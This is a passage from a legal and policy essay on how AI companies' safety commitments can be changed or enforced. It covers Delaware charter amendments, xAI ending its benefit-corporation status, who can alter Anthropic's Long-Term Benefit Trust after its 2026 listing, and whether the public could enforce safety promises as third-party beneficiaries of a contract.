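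An unchangeable contract is a burden if circumstances change, and Davis notes that asking for one may make the other side suspicious. Choi and Triantis argue in *Designing Contract Modification* that the prospect of renegotiating encourages people to sign long-term contracts, because someone who expects a stronger bargaining position later might otherwise wait to sign.

Davis's main reply is that the parties already have a substitute and do not use it. They can agree that if they ever modify their contract, one of them will owe a large sum to a trust with many beneficiaries. In the earlier example, where a release is worth 30 to a developer, owing 50 to such a trust would make a waiver unprofitable. The trust is harder to buy off than a single third party, because a trustee who cancelled the debt in return for a favour would betray the beneficiaries. Davis thinks the device could survive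 the main legal objections, including the rule against contractual penalties. Because parties do not use it, he infers that few want unchangeable contracts.

That inference is reasonable for websites, where the contract mostly affects the people who sign it. It is much weaker for AI safety, because an unchangeable pledge would mostly benefit people outside the contract. We can therefore infer from the unused trust device that companies are unlikely to bind themselves this way unprompted, but we can infer very little about whether they should.

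In professional baseball, a player and his club cannot freely rewrite their contract. According to Davis, the players' union refuses to let a player accept changes that bring him no actual or potential benefit. The union can do this because a collective agreement governs the contract, and the player and club cannot amend that agreement by themselves. AI companies could in principle sign a joint agreement that restricted each one's contracts in a similar way, though all the signatories could still change it together.

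### How a Delaware company changes its charter

A charter looks more permanent than a contract because the company has to file it with the state. But under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company may amend its charter "in any and as many respects as may be desired", including to change its purposes. For most amendments the procedure has three steps:

1. The board passes a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable.
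2. The stockholders vote. The amendment needs a majority of all the outstanding shares entitled to vote, so an unused vote counts against it.
3. The company files a certificate of the amendment with the state.

Only the board can begin the process. As the online textbook Open Casebook explains, stockholders cannot amend the charter against the board's will.

A class of stock gets a separate vote on any amendment that would adversely change the shares' powers, preferences or special rights, even if the shares normally carry no vote. The courts read this protection narrowly. In 2022 the board of Fox Corporation, which has a class of mostly non-voting stock, proposed a charter amendment to shield its officers from some claims for damages. The Delaware courts held that the amendment did not affect a special right of that class. By the same reasoning, a safety purpose that benefits everyone alike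 is probably not a special right of any class. Founders of an AI company who want a particular class to guard that purpose should write the class vote into the charter.

A charter can also require a supermajority, such as 80% of the voting shares. The Delaware Code requires the same 80% vote to repeal that rule, so a bare majority cannot remove it first. Anyone with slightly more than 20% of the votes can therefore block a change, but this helps only if some investors want the company to keep the promise.

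Companies that rely on a voting threshold set by statute also face the risk that the legislature may lower it. Delaware used to require approval from two-thirds of the outstanding shares for a company to become a public benefit corporation or stop being one. The Delaware General Assembly's *HB 341* (2020) reduced this to a majority. Legislators introduced the bill on June 5, and the governor signed it on July 16. Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) explains that the lower threshold also covers mergers with the same effect.

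The change made it easier to adopt public benefit status as well as to abandon it. It also removed stockholders' express right to be paid the court-appraised value of their shares when an ordinary company becomes a public benefit corporation, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020). But it weakened protection for anyone relying on a company to keep its status, because investors with 40% of the shares could have blocked an exit under the old rule and cannot under the new one. A company can restore the old protection by writing a two-thirds vote requirement into its charter.

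### Why boards cannot easily bind their successors

Even a board that sincerely believes in a safety policy would find it difficult under Delaware law to bind future directors to it without stockholder approval. The law gives the current board the power to manage the company unless the statute or charter provides otherwise, and courts have protected that power from restrictions imposed by earlier boards.

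In *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998), a company facing a hostile takeover had changed its defences so that a newly elected board would have to wait six months before removing them to sell to the bidder. The Delaware Supreme Court struck down the provision because it took away part of the new board's authority to manage the company.

*Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003) concerned a merger that NCS's stockholders were certain to approve, because two of them held most of the votes and had already agreed to vote in favour. The contract did not let the board withdraw if a better offer arrived, and one did. The court refused, by three votes to two, to enforce the arrangement, holding that directors could not contract away their continuing duty to the stockholders.

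Boards can still sign loans, leases and other ordinary contracts that outlast them. Courts object when an agreement removes decisions central to the directors' job. A five-year contract to pay for outside safety testing would probably be acceptable, but a board resolution barring all future boards from releasing a certain kind of model would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

In February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in business disputes, ruled on an agreement in which the investment bank Moelis & Company had promised to get its founder's approval before taking a long list of decisions. The court held that restrictions this broad had to be in the charter. Delaware's legislature responded within months with *Senate Bill No. 313* (2024), which lets a company, without amending its charter, promise a current or prospective stockholder that it will not take certain actions,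 or will take them only with someone's consent. Supporters said the bill was not an extensive rewrite of the law, but WHYY's *'Major surgery'* reported that it allowed secret side deals with a powerful stakeholder.

The new rule could help or harm AI safety. A charitable foundation that bought shares in a developer could negotiate a veto over dangerous releases, while an investor impatient for revenue could negotiate a veto over pauses. The company and the stockholder could later cancel either agreement without asking the other stockholders.

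### How xAI gave up its public benefit status

Outsiders may notice little when a company changes its charter. One example is xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded. The Nevada Secretary of State's *Filing History* (2023) records that xAI formed on March 9, 2023 as an ordinary for-profit corporation. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) reports that xAI amended its charter in April 2023 to become a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment", and that it amended the charter again in May 2024 to end that status.

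Nevada's rule for giving up benefit corporation status is stricter than Delaware's. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations*, at least two-thirds of the votes in every class or series of stock must approve the change, including classes that normally cannot vote. If xAI followed this procedure, anyone with more than a third of the votes in a single class could have blocked the change.

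In Nevada, only the company, its directors, certain large shareholders and anyone named for the purpose in the company's own documents can sue to enforce a benefit corporation's duties, so the general public cannot. A shareholder must own at least 2% of a class of the company's shares, or 5% of its parent company. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's public purpose is meant to benefit them. An investor who objects when a company becomes a benefit corporation can demand that it buy back their shares, but the section on giving up that status contains no matching right.

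The filing was public, but the wider public did not learn of it until CNBC reported it in August 2025, about fifteen months later. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI continued in the meantime to describe itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation, most recently in May 2025. The benefit corporation statute does not require a company to announce that it has given up that status.

The public lost fairly little. The statute lets a company assess itself against an outside standard, with no audit, although The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* had reported that an outsider would have to assess the company's compliance every year. xAI's directors had to consider how their decisions affected society but did not have to put those effects first, and the company could not owe damages for failing to create a public benefit. Even so, xAI kept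 a formal commitment in its charter for only about thirteen months.

### Ranking commitments by the consents a change requires

One way to compare commitments is to count the separate consents a company needs to change them. The table assumes that no statute or intended beneficiary blocks the change.

| Commitment | Who must consent to a change | Consents |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on a web page | The manager responsible for it | 1 |
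| Policy reserved for the board | The board | 1, from a more senior body |
| Contract, including a stockholder agreement | The company and the other party | 2 |
| Ordinary charter term | The board and a majority of the voting shares | 2 |
| Charter term with a supermajority | The board and, for example, 80% of the voting shares | 2, the second harder to obtain |
| Charter term with a separate class vote | The board, a majority of the voting shares and a majority of the class | 3 |

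The number of consents required is only a rough guide to how well a commitment will last. A Nevada benefit corporation with three classes of stock needs four consents to give up its status, more than anything in the table, but three come from shareholders and the other from the board. Consents are also independent only if different people control them, and a founder who dominates the board and owns most of each class can supply all four.

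The count also doesn't reflect how much each person would lose from a change. A separate class vote is most useful when the holder of that class has different interests from the other stockholders. Anthropic tried to arrange this by creating a class of stock for its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

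## Who can change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make a majority of Anthropic's board answer to people who would not profit from a risky release. This protection ends if the Trust loses its powers, so outsiders need to know who can weaken or abolish it. Anthropic's lawyers partly explained this in 2023, but the company's stock market listing in November 2026 changed the situation.

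### How the Trust influences the board

The Trust's power comes from its Class T stock. As the company's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the stock would at first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The board now has seven seats, and the Trust can appoint and remove the directors in four of them, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

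Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors. They serve one-year terms and must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments. They can request information, but the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customer confidentiality. The company must also notify the Trust before certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written by a pseudonymous reader of the charter, says these include transferring a sufficiently capable model.

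The trustees do not approve individual releases. Popular AI (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's listing documents deny the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees believed the company was about to release something dangerous, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected.

The Trust's majority has also been less secure than it sounds. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust could have filled his seat but had not done so by October 7, when loops described the board. That left the Trust with three directors and the other stockholders with three, and the chief executive could normally break a tie. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), one of the Trust's four seats has carried an additional approval requirement since the listing.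 The Trust may therefore be able to choose only three of the seven directors by itself.

### The stockholders' failsafe

Morley and colleagues described three ways to make changes that could materially alter the Trust or its rights:

1. The trustees and the stockholders agree to the change.
2. The trustees and the directors agree to it. This route was open only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
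3. A supermajority of the stockholders approves it, with or without the trustees' consent.

The lawyers called the third route a kind of failsafe that would protect the stockholders' interests against the trustees' actions. Anthropic also justified it by saying that the Trust was an experiment and that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. Trustees who choose their own successors could turn out to be incompetent or pursue their own aims, and without an override nobody could remove them. The required supermajority would grow over time because the company expected to need fewer changes as it gained experience and because the stakes would rise.

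These are good reasons to have an override, but they don't establish who should hold it. Under the survival condition, an override is safe only if the people who hold it would lose by using it. Stockholders would typically lose nothing by removing a Trust that was blocking a profitable release. The failsafe therefore gave final authority to the people whose financial interests the Trust was supposed to balance.

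### The argument that the Trust might be powerless

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, argued in 2024 that the Trust might be quite subordinate to stockholders. Anthropic had not revealed how large a supermajority of stockholders was needed to override the Trust, and he thought a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach it easily. These investors might never need to vote, because trustees who knew they could be overridden might avoid provoking them. He also criticised Anthropic for keeping the trust agreement private, and could think of no good reason to do so unless its terms were weak. He accepted that other groups might need to intervene if the Trust failed, and did not argue that it should have as much power as possible.

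Morley and colleagues wrote that the company could enforce the trust agreement, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough. This clause particularly puzzled Stein-Perlman, who worried that it gave stockholders a second way to control the trustees.

The clause has a more ordinary explanation. If a parent leaves money in trust for a child, the child can usually sue a trustee who misuses it. Anthropic's Trust has no such beneficiaries because it is a purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve a stated purpose. Someone else must therefore be able to sue the trustees, and the lawyers cite a Delaware statute that allows the agreement to specify who. Stein-Perlman later reported that an independent person had told him the clause was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules. He had not verified this, but it fits the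 lawyers' account.

Even if the clause is routine, it matters who the enforcers are. Trustees who agreed to weaken the Trust in return for favours would betray its purpose. But the enforcers the lawyers name are the company and its long-standing stockholders, who might be the ones who wanted the change. They have more reason to sue trustees for being too strict than for being too lenient.

### What the earlier charter required

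Stein-Perlman then examined the company's charter, which partly answered his question about the supermajorities. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported that changing the Class T provisions required approval by at least 75% of the board and a stockholder vote that reached a set threshold.

Stockholders could reach that threshold in two ways, both of which became harder over time. The table is based on Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a set of database entries that an AI model has checked against sources.

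| Period | One way to reach the threshold | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Until a year after the Trust's powers had fully phased in | Majorities involving the founders' stock and the preferred stock | 75% of the voting power |
| After that | A combination that includes 75% of the founders' voting common stock | 85% of the voting power |

The 75% in the first row excluded Class T stock and non-voting preferred stock, according to another Longterm Wiki entry. The entries give different start dates for the second period, November 2024 and November 2025. AI Lab Watch expected the Trust to gain its third seat in November 2024, which would make November 2025 the right date.

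The Trust was therefore easier to change than the 85% figure suggests, because founders who supported a change could use the other route. The board requirement was probably the stronger protection. On a board of five, 75% meant four directors, so once the Trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to agree.

This protected the charter, but the trust agreement is a separate document. Morley and colleagues did not mention a board vote when they described the failsafe, so stockholders may have been able to change the agreement without one.

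Some readers of the original AI Lab Watch post were more pessimistic than Stein-Perlman. One argued that few governance structures are very effective, so outsiders should expect this one to be mediocre until they see significant evidence otherwise. Another pointed out that a body can be ineffective because of its design or because its members do not use their powers. The empty board seat in 2026 is a small example of members not using their powers.

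One of Stein-Perlman's complaints was that Anthropic had not said whether the Trust had elected anyone. By October 2026, the directors the Trust had elected were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. Investors are unlikely to object to experienced executives, so these appointments are little evidence of how the Trust would fare in a serious dispute with investors.

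### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Before the listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a structure that would give its seven co-founders voting control over most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. It also amended its charter in September 2026, and loops found no provision in the amended version that would let other stockholders override the Trust. The Class T stock could become ordinary stock only with the consent of the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement.

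The company adopted another charter for the listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that companies file before selling shares to the American public, describes three special classes of stock without economic rights:

- Class T belongs to the Trust. It elects and removes a majority of the directors, but has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company the co-founders organised. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
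- Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders, and votes only on "certain limited matters".

Ordinary investors buy Class A stock, which has one vote per share. Business partners mostly hold Class N, which has no vote unless the law requires one. Zinner reports that after the listing Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, both in Class N. The two investors Stein-Perlman had worried about therefore have no say in general votes.

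The founders now control those votes through the Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new share issues cannot dilute it. The founders keep its votes even if they give away almost all their other shares, and lose them only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders.

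Outside investors lost influence when Anthropic went public. In 2023 the company created a board seat for its later investors to fill, so that their views would be directly represented "into the future". Since the listing, the founders' share has been enough to decide all three seats that do not belong to the Trust. The investors may have thought this a fair exchange for being able to sell their stock on a public market. The Trust kept its four seats, but the investors' loss shows that a formal right to elect a director can disappear when the parties prefer a new arrangement.

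The purpose of the employees' shares is less clear. Popular AI describes Class E as a vote on specified protections. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Together, these accounts suggest that Class E protects the Trust by preventing the founders from overruling it alone. The strength of that protection depends on what proportion of the employees must agree.

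The two readings of the charter are compatible, because loops was describing the version in force before the listing and expected another amendment. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the filing includes arrangements for what happens if Class T, the Trust's special stock, goes away, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

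In early October, neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement that the Trust appeared to have joined was public. According to loops, the voting agreement might restrict the Trust's choice of directors. Two weeks later, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still called the Trust opaque. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counted 33 exhibits in the listing documents, but it is unclear whether the trust agreement was among them. Without the trust agreement, outsiders can't be sure they know every way to change the Trust.

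### Who would refuse to remove the Trust

Suppose the Trust's directors are blocking a release that would raise Anthropic's share price by 5%, and someone proposes to take away the Trust's powers. The table shows each group's part in the decision, assuming Mowshowitz is right about the override.

| Group | Part in the decision | Financial effect of removing the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Must consent, unless others use the override | None, if they have no stake |
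| Directors | Must propose any charter amendment | A gain for those who own stock |
| Founders | Hold 50.1% of the general vote and share the override with employees | A large gain |
| Employees | Share the override with the founders | A gain for those who own stock |
| Class A investors | Cannot outvote the founders on general matters | A gain |
| Class N holders | Have no vote unless the law requires one | A gain |

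Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. A 5% rise from the November 20 closing price of $88.91 would be worth about $1.1 billion to each of them. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them about $210 million of that gain. The pledge greatly reduces the temptation, but a founder might also want to have as much as possible to give away.

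Employees who own stock would also gain, though by smaller amounts. Some may care enough about safety to vote no, but they would be opposing a proposal that their employer's founders supported.

The trustees hold no shares from which they could profit, and their duty to the Trust's purpose gives them a reason to refuse changes that would weaken it. If their consent were necessary, the company could not simply pay them to agree, because they are not supposed to accept payment. Delaware law also gives them a class vote, which they could use to block an ordinary charter amendment that weakened Class T. An override can avoid that vote only if the terms of the stock or the trust agreement already allow it.

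The Trust's directors could also refuse to propose a charter amendment. That would be a strong defence if the override required an amendment, but it would not help if the founders and employees could act through the trust agreement alone.

If the override works without the trustees and directors, only the founders' and employees' losses count in the survival condition. In purely financial terms, both groups would gain from the change, so the condition fails. Pressure from business partners could make a pause even more costly. For example, Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, although Zinner found that only $10 billion of Google's financing remained available after the listing.

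The Trust would then depend on the founders and employees valuing it for reasons other than money. This is quite plausible, since the founders created the Trust and would damage their reputations by abolishing it during a dispute over safety. Organising a vote of employees would also take time and attract attention. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". An override held by the founders and employees means relying on their character as well.

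This arrangement is better for safety than the one Stein-Perlman feared in 2024, in which large outside investors might have removed the Trust to protect their returns. But the founders include Anthropic's chief executive and president, whose work the Trust's directors are supposed to oversee. Managers who disagreed with those directors about a release could try to persuade their employees to help them remove the Trust.

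Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left. Whether that happens depends on what becomes of the founders' part in the override when the Class F share ends. If it lapses, the Trust will be much harder to remove. If it passes to the Class A investors, they will regain some of the power that the 2023 failsafe gave to stockholders and have the same financial reasons to use it.

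## Whether the public counts as a beneficiary with contract rights

Anthropic's insiders can change the Long-Term Benefit Trust without asking the public, although the Trust exists partly for the public's benefit. Under contract law, by contrast, outsiders can sometimes have more power. An intended beneficiary can sue to enforce a contract between other people, and after a certain point those people cannot remove that right without the beneficiary's consent. If everyone a dangerous model might harm had this right, their losses would count in the survival condition, and a developer could not escape its promise by paying its investors to waive it.

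### A promise to repay someone else

The modern American rule began with a one-day loan of $300 from Holly to Fox. Holly owed Lawrence the same amount, so Fox promised Holly that he would repay the money to Lawrence. Fox didn't, and Lawrence sued him. Fox objected that he had no contract with Lawrence, since he had made his promise to Holly.

In *Lawrence v Fox* (1859), New York's highest court ruled for Lawrence. Judge Gray relied on the principle that when one person makes a promise to another for the benefit of a third, the third can sue if the promisor breaks it. His opinion is still the foundation of this area of law, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Lawrence v. Fox, 1859*.

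The judges disagreed about renegotiation. Judge Comstock argued in dissent that Holly could have withdrawn his instruction or forgiven the debt at any time. He thought Lawrence had no right to enforce the arrangement because Holly and Fox alone controlled it. Gray answered that nobody had released Fox, so the court did not need to decide whether Holly could have released him. He doubted that Holly could, because the law presumed that Lawrence had accepted a promise made for his benefit.

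### Who qualifies, and when the parties lose control

Lawrence was one named creditor owed a fixed sum. Courts have found it harder to decide which other outsiders can sue. Many use the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. Under section 302, an outsider is an intended beneficiary if giving them a right is "appropriate to effectuate the intention of the parties" and one of two conditions holds. Either keeping the promise will pay a debt that the promisee owes the outsider, as in Lawrence's case, or the circumstances show that the promisee means the outsider to have the benefit. Anyone else who would gain is an incidental beneficiary.

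Section 313 is stricter about contracts with a government. A company that promises a government it will serve the public does not owe members of the public compensation for the consequences of failing, unless the contract provides for it, or unless the government would be liable to them and a direct claim against the company would be consistent with the contract and the law authorizing it. According to an early draft, such claims may be inappropriate when the government controls how claims are settled, when the cost could impair the service, or when people could insure themselves instead.

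Section 311 matters most for renegotiation. The textbook chapter *Third-Party Beneficiaries* explains that the parties can normally change or cancel the benefit until the beneficiary sues, relies on the promise to their detriment, or agrees to it at either party's request. After that, the right has "vested". In the earlier painter example, the daughter could cancel the job until her father relied on it, perhaps by turning down another painter's discount. The parties can also agree at the outset not to change the terms without the beneficiary's consent. Under Cardozo's rule, two parties can cancel a ban on changes that protects only themselves, but here the beneficiary also holds a right under the ban.

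California has its own version of the test for who qualifies. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye (2019), in *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC*, set out three requirements:

1. The outsider would in fact be likely to benefit from the contract.
2. Providing that benefit was a motivating purpose of the parties. It is not enough that they knew the outsider might gain.
3. Letting the outsider sue is consistent with the objectives of the contract and the reasonable expectations of the parties.

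Sharmalee Goonewardene worked for a travel company that had hired ADP to run its payroll. She said that ADP had miscalculated her pay, and she tried to sue it for breaking its contract with her employer. The court rejected that claim, reasoning that employers hire payroll companies to save themselves trouble and avoid penalties, and that ADP would pass the cost of defending employees' lawsuits on to employers. She could recover her full wages from her employer, which could sue ADP if ADP's mistakes made it liable.

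Cantil-Sakauye contrasted this with *Lucas v. Hamm*, a 1961 case in which people lost an inheritance because a lawyer allegedly drafted a will badly. They could sue the lawyer because his client had wanted to benefit them and was no longer alive to enforce the contract. The requirement of a motivating purpose also limits businesses. In a later appeal, posted on the California Courts website, the supermarket chain Ralphs could not rely on the terms a shopper had accepted from the grocery delivery company Instacart, because neither the shopper nor Instacart had made that contract to help Ralphs.

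British law looks more generous to outsiders. Until 1999, only the parties to a contract could normally enforce it. Oxford University Press notes in a textbook summary that critics called the result a legal "black hole", because the person who suffered the loss could not sue and the person who could sue had often lost nothing. The UK's *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term purports to benefit them and nothing shows that the parties meant to withhold the right. An outsider who is promised a benefit in a contract therefore starts with an advantage in the UK, whereas in California they must prove what motivated the parties.

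The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, but the person need not exist yet when it is made. The parties then need the outsider's consent to alter the right once any of these things has happened:

- The outsider has told the promisor that they accept the term.
- The promisor knows that the outsider has relied on it.
- The outsider has relied on it and the promisor should have foreseen this.

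The parties can avoid all three by stating in the contract that they may change it without the outsider's consent. The Act also excludes company constitutions, the British equivalent of a charter, so the public could not use the Act to enforce a safety purpose written into one.

### Three groups who tried to sue

In January 1969, three companies signed contracts with the US Department of Labor. In return for public money, they promised to open factories in a disused Los Angeles jail and to give 1,600 disadvantaged residents of East Los Angeles training and at least a year's work. According to the residents, the companies provided only 276 jobs and wrongfully ended 229 of them, although the government had paid about $1.25 million. The residents sued for lost wages and training on behalf of up to 2,017 people whom the government had certified as eligible.

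In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies, Inc.* (1974), the California Supreme Court ruled against the residents by four votes to three. Chief Justice Wright accepted that the government had meant to help them, but he saw the jobs as a means of improving the whole neighbourhood, which made the residents incidental beneficiaries. The contracts also left disputes to a government official and required the companies to refund part of their payment for each job they failed to provide. Socoma's refund was about $1,460 per job, while the residents were claiming $5,550. Wright thought that allowing the claim would remove the limit on liability the companies had bargained for.

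Justice Burke argued in dissent that the court should not treat the residents like the public at large, because they were a small, certified group who would have received wages directly. He argued that helping them was one purpose of the contracts, even if improving the neighbourhood was another, and that nothing in the refund clause made refunds the only remedy. Bruce, in *Martinez v. Socoma Companies*, took the decision as evidence that courts needed more workable criteria. The close vote supports that view, since the judges read the same contracts.

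Workers in Wal-Mart's foreign supply chain found it harder to show that Wal-Mart had promised them anything. In 1992 Wal-Mart wrote a code of conduct on pay, hours, forced labour and child labour, and put it into its supplier contracts. The code stated that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection" to monitor the standards. Employees of suppliers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued. They alleged that Wal-Mart knew its suppliers often broke the code, that only 8% of audits in 2004 were unannounced, and that Wal-Mart pressured inspectors to write favourable reports.

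In *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, a federal appeals court rejected the workers' claim. Judge Gould (2009) found that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect its suppliers without accepting a duty to do so. The sentence about inspections appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection", and the contract set out consequences for a supplier that broke the code but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect. The workers also relied on the suppliers' promises to maintain decent conditions, but they could not enforce those promises against Wal-Mart because the suppliers had made them and Wal-Mart had only received them.

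In the third case, the contracts named the claimants and gave them a precise benefit. Drug manufacturers had to sign a standard agreement with the federal health department before Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, would cover their products. In it, they promised to charge certain hospitals and clinics no more than a ceiling price. Santa Clara County, which ran several of these facilities, sued Astra and eight other manufacturers for overcharging.

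The US Supreme Court rejected the claim without dissent. Justice Ginsburg (2011), in *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County*, reasoned that the agreements only repeated duties that a statute already imposed. Because Congress had not let the clinics sue under the statute, they could not sue under agreements that restated it. Thousands of separate lawsuits could also produce conflicting rulings and prevent the department from running the programme consistently. Ginsburg left open whether a government agency could deliberately include a right to sue in one of its contracts.

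### Whether AI safety promises would pass the tests

A member of the public who wanted to enforce an AI company's promise would have to answer five questions. The table gives the likely answers for three kinds of promise as companies usually make them.

| Question | Published safety framework | Pledge to a government | Clause in a cloud or investment contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a contract? | Usually no | Usually no | Yes |
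| Did the parties mean the public to have a right? | Probably not | Probably not | Only if the contract shows it |
| Is the class definite enough? | Rarely | Rarely | Depends on the wording |
| Has the right vested? | No | No | Possibly, if someone has relied on it or sued |
| What could a court do? | Nothing in contract | Nothing in contract | Order performance or award money, within the contract's limits |

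A safety framework is usually not a contract by itself, because its readers have given the company nothing in return. A company can make its framework a contractual duty by including it in another agreement, as Wal-Mart did with its code of conduct. For example, a developer's sales contract with a hospital might include a promise to follow the developer's framework.

The 2023 White House pledges have a similar weakness, since the government does not appear to have given the companies anything in exchange. A government that buys AI services does make a contract, and it could make safety tests a condition of the purchase. If the company skipped them, Section 313 would make it hard for anyone except the government to claim compensation. Turning a pledge into regulation might not let the public sue either. If the White House did this with the 2026 accord and Congress gave private citizens no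 right to sue, the reasoning in *Astra* suggests they could not sue under a standard contract that repeated the rules.

A cloud or investment contract easily meets the requirement that a promise be exchanged for something of value, because the developer receives computing power or money for its promises. It is harder to show that the parties intended to benefit the public. An investor who insists on safety tests may mainly want to protect its money and reputation. The public would then benefit only incidentally, as employees do when their employer hires an accurate payroll company. A statement in the contract that the parties want to protect the public would considerably strengthen the public's claim.

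The claimant would then have to explain why a court should not leave the investor to enforce the clause. The California court could leave enforcement to Goonewardene's employer because ADP's mistakes would cost the employer money. An investor in an AI company may instead have an incentive not to enforce the clause. A claimant could therefore argue that the public is closer to the disappointed heirs in *Lucas v. Hamm*, who had nobody else to enforce the promise for them. That argument is reasonable, but a court might reject it because the investor, unlike the dead client in *Lucas*, is able to sue and merely prefers not to.

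They should also check who has promised what. A cloud provider may reserve the right to cut off a developer that breaks its safety rules. That right resembles Wal-Mart's right to inspect, and the public probably could not force the provider to exercise it. The same problem would arise if Anthropic's roadmap became part of a contract, because Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments."

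A contract does not need to name the members of the class. In *Shell v. Schmidt* (1954), twelve war veterans enforced a builder's promise to the federal government to build homes for veterans to certain specifications. Wright distinguished their case from that of the East Los Angeles residents because the law behind the builder's promise allowed the government to obtain compensation for the buyers. A promise to protect "humanity" identifies everyone, but an American court would probably treat it as a promise to the public at large. "Anyone living in the UK" might be a clear enough description under the British Act, and could include people who are not yet born.

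A large class of beneficiaries makes the promise harder to remove if each member holds a separate right, because the developer cannot simply pay one person to waive it. Every member would have to agree, like the 1,000 residents in the earlier example. A court would more readily accept a narrower class, but the developer could also more easily pay its members for a waiver.

Vesting is a serious obstacle even for a well-defined class. An AI company's promise doesn't change what most people do, so they could not show that they had relied on it. A business that built a product around a model might be able to. Anyone else could try to sue before the parties changed the contract, but the parties choose when to change it and may grant a waiver in private. In the UK, people might be able to secure their rights just by writing to the developer to accept the promise, if the contract did not exclude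 this. Under the Restatement, an acceptance counts only if one of the parties has asked for it.

A company can also avoid the vesting rules by promising less at the outset. The British Act limits changes that the parties make by agreement but, according to the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 Explanatory Notes*, it does not affect a term that already lets one party make changes alone. If a developer promised a customer that it would follow its framework "as updated from time to time", a beneficiary would have a right only to what the current version required.

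The British Act gives a successful claimant any remedy that a party to the contract could have got, including a court order to perform the promise. American courts can also make such orders, though they have discretion to refuse. When a company has contracted with a government, an order may be easier to get than compensation, because section 313 specifically restricts claims for consequential losses. The claimant would still need to be an intended beneficiary and to learn of the planned release in time to stop it. In either country, the limits on a promise generally apply to the beneficiary too, so if the investor has agreed that its only remedy is a refund, the public is unlikely to get more.

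### A clause that would give the public a right

A developer and an investor who wanted the public to be able to enforce a safety promise could write something like this:

> The Developer promises the Investor, and every adult living in California, that it will not release a new model until the Tester has certified that the model passed the tests in the schedule. One of the parties' purposes in making this promise is to protect those residents. Any of those residents may ask a court to order the Developer to keep the promise, but not to award damages. No change to this clause or waiver of it takes effect until two years after the parties publish that change or waiver. This clause prevails over any other term of the contract.

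The wording identifies the class of beneficiaries, states the motivating purpose that California requires, and expressly grants the right to sue, so a judge does not have to infer it. Excluding damages protects the developer from ruinous claims, which were one of the concerns in *Martinez*.

The two-year delay is what limits renegotiation. The residents hold the right, and section 311 allows the original contract to restrict later changes to it, so the parties should not be able to drop the delay on their own. At the earlier example's cost of 1 per day, waiting two years would cost the developer 730, far more than it could gain from a waiver.

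A Delaware court might still object that such a broad promise took too much authority from future boards, so a clause covering one model or a few years would be safer. Residents who sued in federal court would also have to show a concrete injury of their own.

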